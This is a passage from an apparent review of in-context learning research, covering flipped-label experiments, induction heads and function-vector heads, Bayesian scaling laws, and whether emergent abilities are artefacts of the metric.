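For text-davinci-002 this gives q = 0.84. For any model that scores exactly 50%, q is 0.5. GPT-3 may thus have followed the flipped labels half the time, or it may have been guessing, and its score would be the same either way. A model that falls from 90% to 60% stays above 50%, yet its q is already 0.375. If q rises smoothly with size, 50% is just the point where the model begins to follow the flipped labels more often than not.

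The claim that small models don't flip their answers is also partly true by definition, because Jerry Wei and colleagues class the 175B GPT-3 as "small" on the grounds that it behaves like the smaller models. OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so better training could explain their results as easily as more parameters could. The cleanest evidence comes from the three PaLM models, of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, which were trained on the same data with the same procedure. Their lowest score with fully flipped labels was 31%.

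### Labels without meaning

Replacing "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar" removes the conflict. The new labels have no meaning related to the task, so the model has to learn from the examples how inputs map to labels. In the Google experiments, small models lost far more accuracy from this change than large ones, and extra examples helped large models more.

On sentiment, subjectivity, financial sentiment and question type, even small models often beat guessing. Textual entailment was much harder. PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B stayed around chance, while PaLM-540B did well, as did OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which scored above 80%. On hate speech, PaLM's jump came at a smaller scale, between 8 and 62 billion parameters. With 100 test items, a model that guesses will typically score between 40% and 60%, so the smaller models could have learned a little without their scores showing it.

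I would also hesitate to call the entailment result purely a failure of task learning, because a model that cannot judge entailment will fail whatever the labels are. The smaller GPT-3 models stayed near chance on ANLI, a similar test, even with ordinary labels. By contrast, a model that understands sentiment only has to learn which of "foo" and "bar" means positive and which means negative.

A task that cannot have appeared in a model's training data avoids part of this problem. Kossen and colleagues took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models who had written each one. The training data may have covered author identification in general, but it could not have covered how these two people write. All the LLaMA-2 models, including the 7B one, beat guessing, and the larger ones did better. Of all the models tested, only the instruction-tuned Falcon-7B failed. This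 is the best evidence that task learning is real, and it shows task learning in models well below the sizes in the Google study.

Instruction tuning has opposite effects on the two label tests. With meaningless labels, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points and almost caught up with PaLM-62B. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. Jerry Wei and colleagues think instruction tuning strengthens the ability to learn from examples, but strengthens reliance on the labels' familiar meanings even more. This makes sense, because instruction tuning uses labels with their ordinary meanings. But it can't be a general rule, because text-davinci-002, the model that followed the flipped labels most completely, came from a family that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The researchers left that family out of this comparison because they could not tell whether instruction tuning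 was its only difference from GPT-3.

Labels can also override meaning when the examples contain no rule to learn. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. The models saw eight examples, all labelled "cat", and then descriptions of dogs, such as an animal that barks and fetches sticks. They preferred "dog" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the examples used both labels. Another version drew the labels from five irrelevant words (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb). Four models put 42–67% of the probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

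Liu concludes that the models treat whatever appears in the label position as the complete list of possible answers. This agrees with Min's group that the label set is important. But it differs from following flipped labels, which requires a model to connect each kind of input with its new label. After eight "cat" labels in a row, "cat" is also a fairly reasonable guess. The tests were small, with ten items per class.

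### Whether small models can flip

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to eight examples with flipped labels. Kumar concluded that models of this size cannot override the meaning of a label, mainly because the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero in every condition.

That number could not have been anything else. Let y* be the true label, φ(y*) the label that the flipped examples call for, and f(x) the model's answer. The override rate is

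$$P\big[f(x) = y^* \ \text{and}\ f(x) = \varphi(y^*)\big].$$

Flipping always changes the label, so no answer can equal both y* and φ(y*). A model that followed the flipped examples perfectly would also score zero, so the metric cannot show whether small models can flip labels.

The accuracies in the same paper do say something, and they point the other way. These are the results on SST-2 with eight examples, with q calculated by the formula above:

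| Model | Correct examples | Flipped examples | Share following the flip (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 55.8% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 81.6% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8% | 60.9% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
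| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 63.0% | 35% |

The base Llama-3.1-8B clearly knew the task, since its accuracy was 90.5% with no examples. Accuracy fell to 66.4% with four flipped examples and 37.4% with eight, so eight were enough to reverse most of its answers, and more would probably have lowered accuracy further. The model meets the Google criterion with a twentieth of the parameters and a quarter of the examples of the GPT-3 model that did not meet it.

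The table also supports the Google finding on instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B resisted more than its base version on six of the eight tasks, including SST-2.

Some other low scores in the paper are less convincing as evidence of flipping. On ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, the very small Gemma-3-1B scored 35.9% with eight flipped examples, but it had scored 30.2% with no examples, so its answers were already mostly wrong. The labels did affect it, since it scored 73.0% with correct examples.

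The flipping test of Wang, Tse and Zhu has the same problem. They scored answers against the flipped labels, so higher is better. All seven models improved with examples, from 34–39 with none to 41–47 with 32, averaged over the 16 datasets. Wang, Tse and Zhu conclude that models near a billion parameters can learn unfamiliar associations from a prompt. But before seeing any examples, six of the seven already agreed more with the flipped labels than with the true ones, so on average they had very little knowledge of these tasks to override. The experiment is decent evidence of weak task learning in very small models, but does little to show that they can override a strong prior.

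Kossen and colleagues address the Google claims, finding that models could follow flipped labels significantly better than chance and that smaller models changed their predictions too. But the predictions stayed less certain than with correct labels, and the gap levelled off rather than closing as examples filled the context window. Telling the model in words that the labels were flipped helped only at first. The labels "A" and "B" were equally easy to learn whichever way they were assigned, and took more examples than correct labels but fewer than flipped ones. Prior knowledge seems to have a lasting effect that examples can outweigh but not remove.

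The order of the examples also mattered. When a prompt contained one block of correct labels and an equally large block of flipped ones, the models favoured whichever block came last, whereas an ideal learner would have treated both blocks equally.

### Learning in the formal sense

Researchers have also asked whether in-context learning counts as learning under a mathematical definition. The usual definition is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a learner sees labelled examples and must produce a rule that, with high probability, has a small error. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, built the first PAC framework for in-context learning and derived bounds on how many examples it needs. They concluded that, in their setting, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning one.

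de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, reaches a different conclusion with a stricter definition. The examples in the prompt come from a distribution P and the test set E from another distribution Q over the same kind of input. The learner f has learned the task if, for a small error ε and a small failure probability δ,

$$\Pr\big[\text{error}(f, E) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

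whatever P and Q are. PAC learning does not restrict how a learner works, so a fixed model together with the examples in its prompt qualifies as one. That is the sense in which in-context learning is learning. It has the right form, and only experiments can show how often it meets the bound.

De Wynter tested four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) on nine tasks, with 0 to 100 examples and about 1.89 million predictions per model. To keep models from succeeding just by recognising a known task, de Wynter used mostly strings of arbitrary symbols as inputs and deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned a task should score about 95%. One task was to say whether a binary string has an even number of zeros (parity), and another was to say whether a string contains "abcabb". The table shows the best average score over the models for any prompting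 style, next to the score of the best conventional method, such as a decision tree or a small neural network, where de Wynter tested one.

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Verify a path visiting every point of a graph | 89% | – |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 84% |
| Parity | 80% | 95% |
| Complete a path through a maze | 77% | – |
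| Check a sequence of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Check a solution to a maze | 63% | – |
| Check whether a string is reversed | 61% | 72% |
| Compute a vending machine's balance | 16% | – |

Most of the best results came with 50 or 100 examples. Performance varied a lot between similar tasks. Scores for finding a pattern and checking a maze were 31 points apart, although in theory both tasks need the same simple kind of machine. Replacing the task description with random words lowered performance when there were few examples, but with enough examples the random words worked about as well as the real description. The differences between the four models also narrowed with more examples.

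Models generalise poorly when Q moves away from P. De Wynter built five test sets at increasing distances from the examples, and average accuracy fell with distance for every model. The decline was steepest for chain-of-thought prompts, where the model reasons step by step, with a fitted slope of −1.4 compared with −0.4 for prompts with examples alone. De Wynter argues from this that models pick up statistical regularities of the prompt rather than the rule behind them. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a similar result by Hill and colleagues, who trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to do least-squares regression from examples. The ability broke down when the distribution of prompts changed, which should not have happened if the networks were really carrying out least squares.

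Some of this evidence is less damaging than it looks. Textbook PAC learning assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, and many ordinary learners fail when they don't. De Wynter's conventional methods also got worse under distribution shift on every task except parity. They beat prompting on three of five tasks, but they could train on 2,000 examples while the prompts held at most 100, so the comparison is not like for like.

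The models improved with more examples partly because they learned the answer format. With two examples and no description, they averaged 16% on parity, where random guessing would score 50%. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, so much of the improvement from 16% must come from learning the format. On the vending-machine sum, where format was not the main obstacle, more examples made almost no difference.

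In one side experiment, every example given to GPT-4o carried the negative label. Its average accuracy on balanced test sets rose slightly or stayed level, instead of collapsing as it had for Liu's models. GPT-4o is instruction-tuned and usually had a description of the task, so the difference may have nothing to do with size, but the result suggests that the collapse is not inevitable.

De Wynter's study tests models from 2023 and 2024 on artificial tasks, using single calls. It excludes reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but remain brittle. It doesn't compare different sizes of the same model, so it cannot establish how generalisation changes with scale.

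### What depends on size

The claim about scale that has held up best is from Pan and colleagues, who found that across the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, task recognition alone gave reasonable accuracy but did not improve with larger models or more examples, while task learning improved with both. The later results fit this claim if the trend is read as gradual. In LLaMA-2, random labels reduced log-likelihood on textual entailment by 0.03 at 7 billion parameters, 0.06 at 13 billion and 0.22 at 70 billion. On sentiment, the reduction was already 0.42 at 7 billion, not much less than the 0.51 at 70 billion. Part of the increase on entailment comes from better general ability, since the smaller models did little or no better than guessing on that task even with correct labels.

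Small models can learn from labels, contrary to the idea that this requires a minimum size. A 7B model learned to tell two strangers' writing apart, and an 8B model reversed its judgement of film reviews after eight examples. Between 1 and 12 billion parameters, the model family and its later training seem to matter more than size: Llama-3.2-3B followed flipped labels more often than Gemma-3-12B did. The finding that PaLM succeeded on entailment with "foo" and "bar" as labels only at large scale is still valid, but it covers one task in one model family. None of these comparisons include the leading models of late 2026.

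Methods other than adding parameters can also improve the balance between the two abilities. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities through pretraining and found that the two compete, and that in-context learning is worse where the competition is stronger. When the researchers combined two small models to draw on both abilities, the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

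## How learning from context arises inside a model, and what size adds

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information between tokens. At every position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then combines their information according to those weights. The other parts of a layer work on one position at a time. Anything a model takes from the examples in its prompt must therefore pass through attention heads, so they are the natural place to look for the source of in-context learning.

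### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism uses two attention heads to continue a repeated pattern. For example, a model might have to predict what follows the second A in the sequence A B C A, where each letter is a token.

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" looks one position back from every token and records what it finds there. The position of B now also carries the information "comes after A", and the position of C carries "comes after B".
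2. In a later layer, an "induction head" working at the second A searches the earlier positions for "comes after A" and finds it at B.
3. The induction head copies B forward, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

In a story that has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", these two heads make "Dursley" likelier after the next "Mrs". They also cause errors, because they make the first "Mrs Potter" harder to predict. The second head needs the first head's output, so an ordinary single-layer transformer cannot do this.

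*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines induction heads by a test on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the probability of that following token. Because the sequence is random, the model cannot be reciting a familiar phrase.

### In-context learning measured by loss

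Olsson and colleagues did not measure in-context learning by few-shot accuracy. They used the loss late in a text minus the loss early in it,

$$S = L_{500} - L_{50},$$

where the subscripts are token positions. A negative score means that the model predicts the 500th token better than the 50th, having seen more text. In trained models the difference was about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), so the model's typical probability on the correct token was about 1.5 times higher at position 500.

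They studied 34 models, including small ones with one to six layers and a series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the difference was under 0.15 nats early in training, jumped to about 0.4 and then stayed there. The jump came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, somewhat earlier in the smallest models, and induction heads formed over the same period. In the large models, the jump came only 1–2% of the way through training.

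By this measure, a two-layer model learns from context about as well as one with 13 billion parameters. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, and the measure removes that advantage by subtracting the loss at position 50. The scale at which in-context learning appears therefore depends on which kind is meant. A model needs only two layers to have lower loss later in a text, but examples greatly improved three-digit addition only in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

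The evidence that induction heads cause the drop in loss is strong for small models. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could match on the previous token. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and two-layer models developed it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents this as causal evidence. Disabling induction heads in small attention-only models also removed almost all in-context learning.

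For the large models, the only evidence is that induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves, and this coincidence is less striking with about 15 checkpoints per model. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may instead be learning at this point to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as just one result. They also trained each model only once, and chance can affect which attention patterns a model acquires.

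Translating a sentence or labelling a review seems to take more than copying, and some heads that pass the random-token test also match by meaning. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head attended to corresponding words across English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, compared with roughly 25% if attention were spread evenly. This makes it plausible that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning, though a few hand-picked heads cannot show how much.

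### From copying to few-shot tasks

In a rival explanation, certain attention heads output function vectors, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding these vectors to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that only some of the heads responsible behave like induction heads.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over ordinary prompts for a task, inserted the average into a run with shuffled answers, and measured how much the correct answer's probability rose. They then disabled heads of each kind and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each.

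Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads, and increasingly so in larger models. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed intact. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. By contrast, the loss score used by Olsson's group depended more on induction heads in models above 345 million parameters. Much of the disagreement between the studies therefore comes from measuring different things.

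Seven of the models came from Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same order. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, while none had changed in the other direction. They speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism. This does not fully explain why few-shot accuracy was already rising around step 1,000, well before the function-vector heads appeared.

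### Training with more or less copying

If a model had to learn copying before it could learn few-shot tasks, less practice at copying should make it worse at those tasks. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this with two one-billion-parameter models trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they left out of the loss every token it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens, which also shows how often copying works in ordinary text.

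The altered model developed fewer and weaker induction heads and did not show the sudden drop in loss. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, while leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying. Yet on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital, the altered model averaged 19.5% with five examples, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model.

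Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such examples, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 15.1% and the altered model's rose to 22.1%, probably because the altered model's training had discouraged repetition. Both models began to improve on these tasks at about the same point in training, so the sudden formation of induction heads is not a precondition for this kind of few-shot learning. But some induction heads survived, and a weaker version of the mechanism may have been enough. Accuracy was low throughout, and the main comparison used only one training run for each model, although a test at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

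Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did the reverse by adding practice at copying. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters with the same compute, either on natural text alone or with short snippets mixed in. Each snippet was a random span of 20 tokens followed by the same span again, by the span reversed, or by one of these two chosen at random. At first, a snippet accompanied about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training.

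At the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced induction heads two or three layers earlier in the network, but few-shot scores did not consistently improve. Average scores on 14 standard benchmarks hardly differed at any size (at a billion parameters, 24.2% for natural text and 24.3% for the best mixture). Several of those benchmarks are very hard for such small models, which leaves little room for a difference. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the billion-parameter model trained on natural text did best.

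Sabry and Belz conclude that a model can develop a mechanism without depending on it. The results at the two smaller sizes support this better than those at the largest. At a billion parameters, the model trained on natural text also had the strongest early induction heads, so its better few-shot results are not evidence against induction. Disabling the top 2% of induction heads in each layer cut that model's score on the simpler tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. For the model trained with forward-copying snippets, the drops were 14.5% and 2.6%.

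This seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt, who found that induction heads hardly mattered in large models. But Sabry and Belz did not separate out heads that also carry function vectors, and when Yin and Steinhardt skipped that step, they too found that disabling induction heads did more damage than disabling random heads. Induction heads remain important for tasks that consist of continuing a sequence. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling them reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model also did much worse but stayed above chance.

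Training data also affects the mechanism in less direct ways. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), longer contexts delay the formation of induction heads. Training on a pattern also does not guarantee that a model develops heads for it. Sabry and Belz's models developed almost no heads that copied backwards, even after training on reversed spans.

### Copying by size in the Pythia models

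In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia models on sequences of random tokens, which could not have occurred in training. The simplest task was to continue a ten-token pattern that had appeared once before. In a harder version, the two occurrences had different random gaps inserted into them. In a third task, the prompt showed lists of four words, each list followed by its second word, and the model had to give the second word of a new list.

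| Parameters | Exact copying | Copying across gaps | Second word of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 160 million | 51.8% | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| 410 million | 99.3% | 45.2% | 12.8% |
| 1 billion | 98.6% | 55.6% | 15.7% |
| 2.8 billion | 99.7% | 76.1% | 18.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 99.8% | 58.9% | 24.2% |
| 12 billion | 99.9% | 70.7% | 22.4% |

Exact copying was close to perfect from 410 million parameters up, and copying across gaps improved unevenly after that. On the third task, even the largest models did no better than a program that repeats one of the four words at random. (They did well when the answer was the first or last word.)

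The failure of the 70-million-parameter model is surprising, since Olsson's group found induction heads in smaller models and Yin and Steinhardt found them in this one. The model probably fails because Niu and colleagues count only the most probable token, and an induction head can raise the probability of the right token, and so lower the loss, without making it the most probable one.

Niu and colleagues also found that models copied rare tokens less accurately than common ones, using a token's place in the tokenizer's vocabulary as a rough guide to its frequency. The gap was similar across model sizes and persisted through training. They argue that in-context learning is therefore neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm that works regardless of its inputs. Their case against memorisation is convincing. The gap also contradicts the claim that induction heads copy any token equally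 well, but it doesn't rule out a copying circuit, because such a circuit would also make more mistakes with tokens the model has rarely seen and represents poorly.

The checkpoints support the early timing. Copying was absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000, or between about 1 and 2 billion tokens, though no checkpoint in between shows how sudden the change was. Single-word translation improved gradually for most of training, and it also improved with model size. The abrupt start seems to be limited to simple copying and not a feature of in-context learning as a whole.

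### Examples as evidence about the task

The Bayesian account describes what in-context learning achieves and leaves open which heads do the work. It assumes that training has given the model a set of possible tasks, each with a prior probability. Every example is evidence about which task the text belongs to. By Bayes' rule, after a set of examples D the probability of task T is

$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,\rho(T)}{\sum_{m} P(D \mid T_m)\,\rho(T_m)},$$

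where ρ is the prior. The model then predicts by averaging over the tasks, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose a prompt lists English words, each followed by another word. The task might be translation into French or finding an English synonym, and a pair such as "big → grand" fits both. Let the prior be 0.1 for translation and 0.9 for synonyms, and let a typical pair in the prompt have probability 0.8 under translation and 0.2 under synonyms. After one example, the weights are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the probability of translation is 0.08/0.26, or 31%. Each further example multiplies the odds by four:

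| Examples | Probability that the task is translation | Probability of the next correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 97% | 78% |
| 5 | 99% | 79% |

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this into a formula for the probability of the next correct example after n examples:

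$$p(n) = w_n P^+ + (1 - w_n)\,P^-, \qquad w_n = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\rho^-}{\rho^+}\left(\dfrac{P^-}{P^+}\right)^{Kn}}.$$

wₙ is the probability of the right task after n examples. P⁺ is the probability of an example under that task, and P⁻ is its probability under the alternatives. Their priors are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. K measures how much the model learns from each example. The table uses K = 1, and with K = 0.5 the same rise would take twice as many examples. A smaller ρ⁺ delays the rise but does not change its final level, P⁺, which reflects how well the model knows the task.

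They tested the Bayesian law on small GPT-2-style models trained on text from five artificial random processes. It fitted complete curves about as well as the alternatives, though slightly worse than the best one. When they fitted each law to only the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the smallest error, 0.049 compared with 0.062 for a power law.

That is decent evidence for the formula, but weaker evidence that models perform Bayesian updating. Several different formulas fit nearly as well, and text drawn from five known processes is a case where Bayes' rule is the best strategy. The law also ignores the order of the examples, whereas Kossen and colleagues found that models favour the most recent ones. Because it assumes a fixed list of tasks, it explains how models recognise a known task better than how they learn a new mapping.

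Arora and colleagues then tuned the small models on one of the five processes. This shifted the prior towards that process, though larger models needed more tuning data before their prior shifted. If tuning mainly lowers the prior of a behaviour, enough examples in the prompt can bring the behaviour back.

### Why larger models follow the context more closely

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation of why larger models are easier to sway with wrong labels. In its simplest case, a one-layer transformer is given M examples of a linear rule and predicts the answer for a new input. Inputs vary along many directions, some more than others. The model's size is its rank r, the number of directions it can use. The best model of rank r uses the r directions with the most variation.

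Let s² be the part of the answer's variance that comes from directions the model covers, ξ² the part from directions it misses, and σ² the variance of random errors in the examples' labels. For a model trained on long prompts, the expected squared error is then approximately

$$E(r) \approx \xi^2 + \frac{(r+1)\,s^2 + r\,\xi^2 + r\,\sigma^2}{M}.$$

A larger r reduces the first term because the model captures more of the rule. But it increases the second term because the model has to estimate more from the same few examples and so fits more of their noise.

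Suppose a model is given 16 examples whose answers have variance 1, half of it from the first two directions and half from the next six. With correct labels, a rank-2 model has an error of 0.66 and a larger, rank-8 model has an error of 0.56. Adding label noise with variance 1 raises these errors to 0.78 and 1.06. The larger model then does worse than a program that always answers zero, which has an error of 1.

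Shi and colleagues prove a similar result for a two-layer network, where size means the number of attention heads. In their example, where two of eight features are important, the smaller network picks up half as much irrelevant noise as the larger one. They also inserted irrelevant sentences into prompts for two Llama 2 models. The 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the relevant sentence, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both the relevant and the irrelevant ones.

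The theory explains sensitivity to random mistakes better than it explains the flipped-label results. Reversing every label creates a different but perfectly consistent rule, rather than adding noise. Unlike real models, the theory's models have no earlier bias toward one rule over its opposite, so they have nothing to override. Rank and head count are also crude proxies for size, because a larger language model differs from a smaller one in much more than how many directions it can use.

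### Why larger models know more tasks

Size also affects which tasks a model learns in training, and so which ones examples can later call up. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that small models neglect rare tasks even with unlimited data. In their simplified setting, every task consists of features, and a network of width N has room for N of them. The best network keeps those with the highest utility,

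$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j},$$

where π is how often task k occurs and λ is how much its feature j contributes to solving it.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features of each contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.059, and the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, but with room for a fifth it would learn that task's best feature.

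Training adds a second obstacle. A small network learns something when a rare task appears, but updates from common tasks overwrite it before the rare task appears again. A larger network has learned the common tasks well enough that they cause only weak updates, so it keeps what it learned from the rare task and can build on it.

Huang and colleagues checked this by training language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with two invented tasks mixed in. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was to add them in modular arithmetic. The tasks appeared at frequencies from about a thousand instances per training batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they could also solve instances they had not seen. Models learned less well when the same number of instances came in less frequent bursts,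 as expected if models forget between bursts. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction needed for the comparison task, while in the billion-parameter model the overlap was close to zero.

These tasks were only three tokens long and the models learned them in their weights, so the experiment does not measure in-context learning directly. It is still relevant under the Bayesian account, because a task the model did not learn in training has no prior probability for examples to raise. Making a task more common in the training data also helped smaller models learn it, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be more efficient than adding parameters.

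## Emergent abilities and the argument that they come from the metric

In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. In practice, they looked for a score that stays near chance over a range of model sizes and then rises well above chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would predict that larger models also score near chance, so they concluded that nobody could predict such an ability from those scores.

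Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, distinguished two properties of emergence, sharpness and unpredictability. An ability emerges sharply if it goes from absent to present over a small increase in scale, and unpredictably if nobody can say beforehand at what scale this will happen. A change can be sharp but predictable, as when water freezes abruptly at a known temperature. Taken literally, the 2022 definition requires neither property. A family of models whose accuracy rose evenly from 0% to 80% would satisfy it, since the smallest model lacks the ability and the largest has it.

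Deciding which abilities count as emergent takes some judgement. Two members of Wei's group hand-sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection, and admitted that "near-random" is subjective. They listed 25 tasks as first emerging with GPT-3 or with LaMDA, a family of Google models with up to 137 billion parameters. They put "modified arithmetic" on that list but classed "simple arithmetic" as improving smoothly.

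### The reported thresholds

These are some of the thresholds that Wei and colleagues collected. The last column gives the next smaller model in the same family, taken from their list of models.

| Task | Chance | First model above chance | Training compute (FLOPs) | Next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | about 0% | GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7B |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | about 0% | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13B |
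| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13B |
| MMLU | 25% | Gopher 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.1B |
| MMLU | 25% | Chinchilla 70B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.1B |
| Word in Context (word meaning) | 50% | PaLM 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62B |

On MMLU, the thresholds differ by a factor of four in parameters but by less than two in compute. The closeness in compute may not reflect a real regularity, because training compute rises about fortyfold between the models on either side of the threshold for Gopher, and about sixtyfold for Chinchilla (last column). The score could have risen steadily anywhere within those gaps, and the plot would still show a jump.

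An ability is said to emerge when scores rise above chance, but a model at that threshold can still get most problems wrong. The 13B GPT-3 counts as the point where three-digit arithmetic emerges, yet it got fewer than 10% of those problems right in Brown and colleagues' original report. Some thresholds also occur at very small sizes. Training a model to write out intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters.

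The parameter counts at which abilities emerge have since dropped a good deal. Wei's group already knew of 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM 62B beat chance while the larger GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that LLaMA-13B can outperform GPT-3 175B on MMLU despite using less compute. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested base models on simple addition and subtraction. LLaMA 3 8B got everything right, and OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 98.5%.

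A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. The half-billion-parameter Qwen2 was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which took about 3.6 × 10²² FLOPs by the 6ND formula, more than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 took. The parameter count at which an ability appears has fallen much further than the training compute.

### The argument from the metric

Wei and colleagues had themselves suggested that all-or-nothing scoring might disguise gradual improvement as emergence. Schaeffer's group turned the suggestion into a quantitative argument:

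1. A model's loss per token falls smoothly as the model grows, for example as a power law (N/c)^α with α negative.
2. The probability p of producing the correct token is e raised to the power of minus the loss, so p rises smoothly too.
3. Exact-match scoring counts an answer only if all L of its tokens are correct. If the tokens are independent of one another, this happens with probability p^L.
4. While p climbs from low to moderate values, p^L stays close to zero, and then it rises steeply. On a plot against model size, that looks like a new ability.

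Put together,

$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^L = \exp\!\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big)^{L}.$$

They contrast this with token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. It is roughly L(1 − p), a straight line in p. For an answer of five tokens:

| p, chance that a token is correct | Exact-match accuracy, p⁵ | Expected edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
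|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3.1% | 2.50 |
| 0.60 | 7.8% | 2.00 |
| 0.70 | 16.8% | 1.50 |
| 0.80 | 32.8% | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 59.0% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 77.4% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 95.1% | 0.05 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 5 points of accuracy, and going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 26, but both steps reduce the edit distance by half a token.

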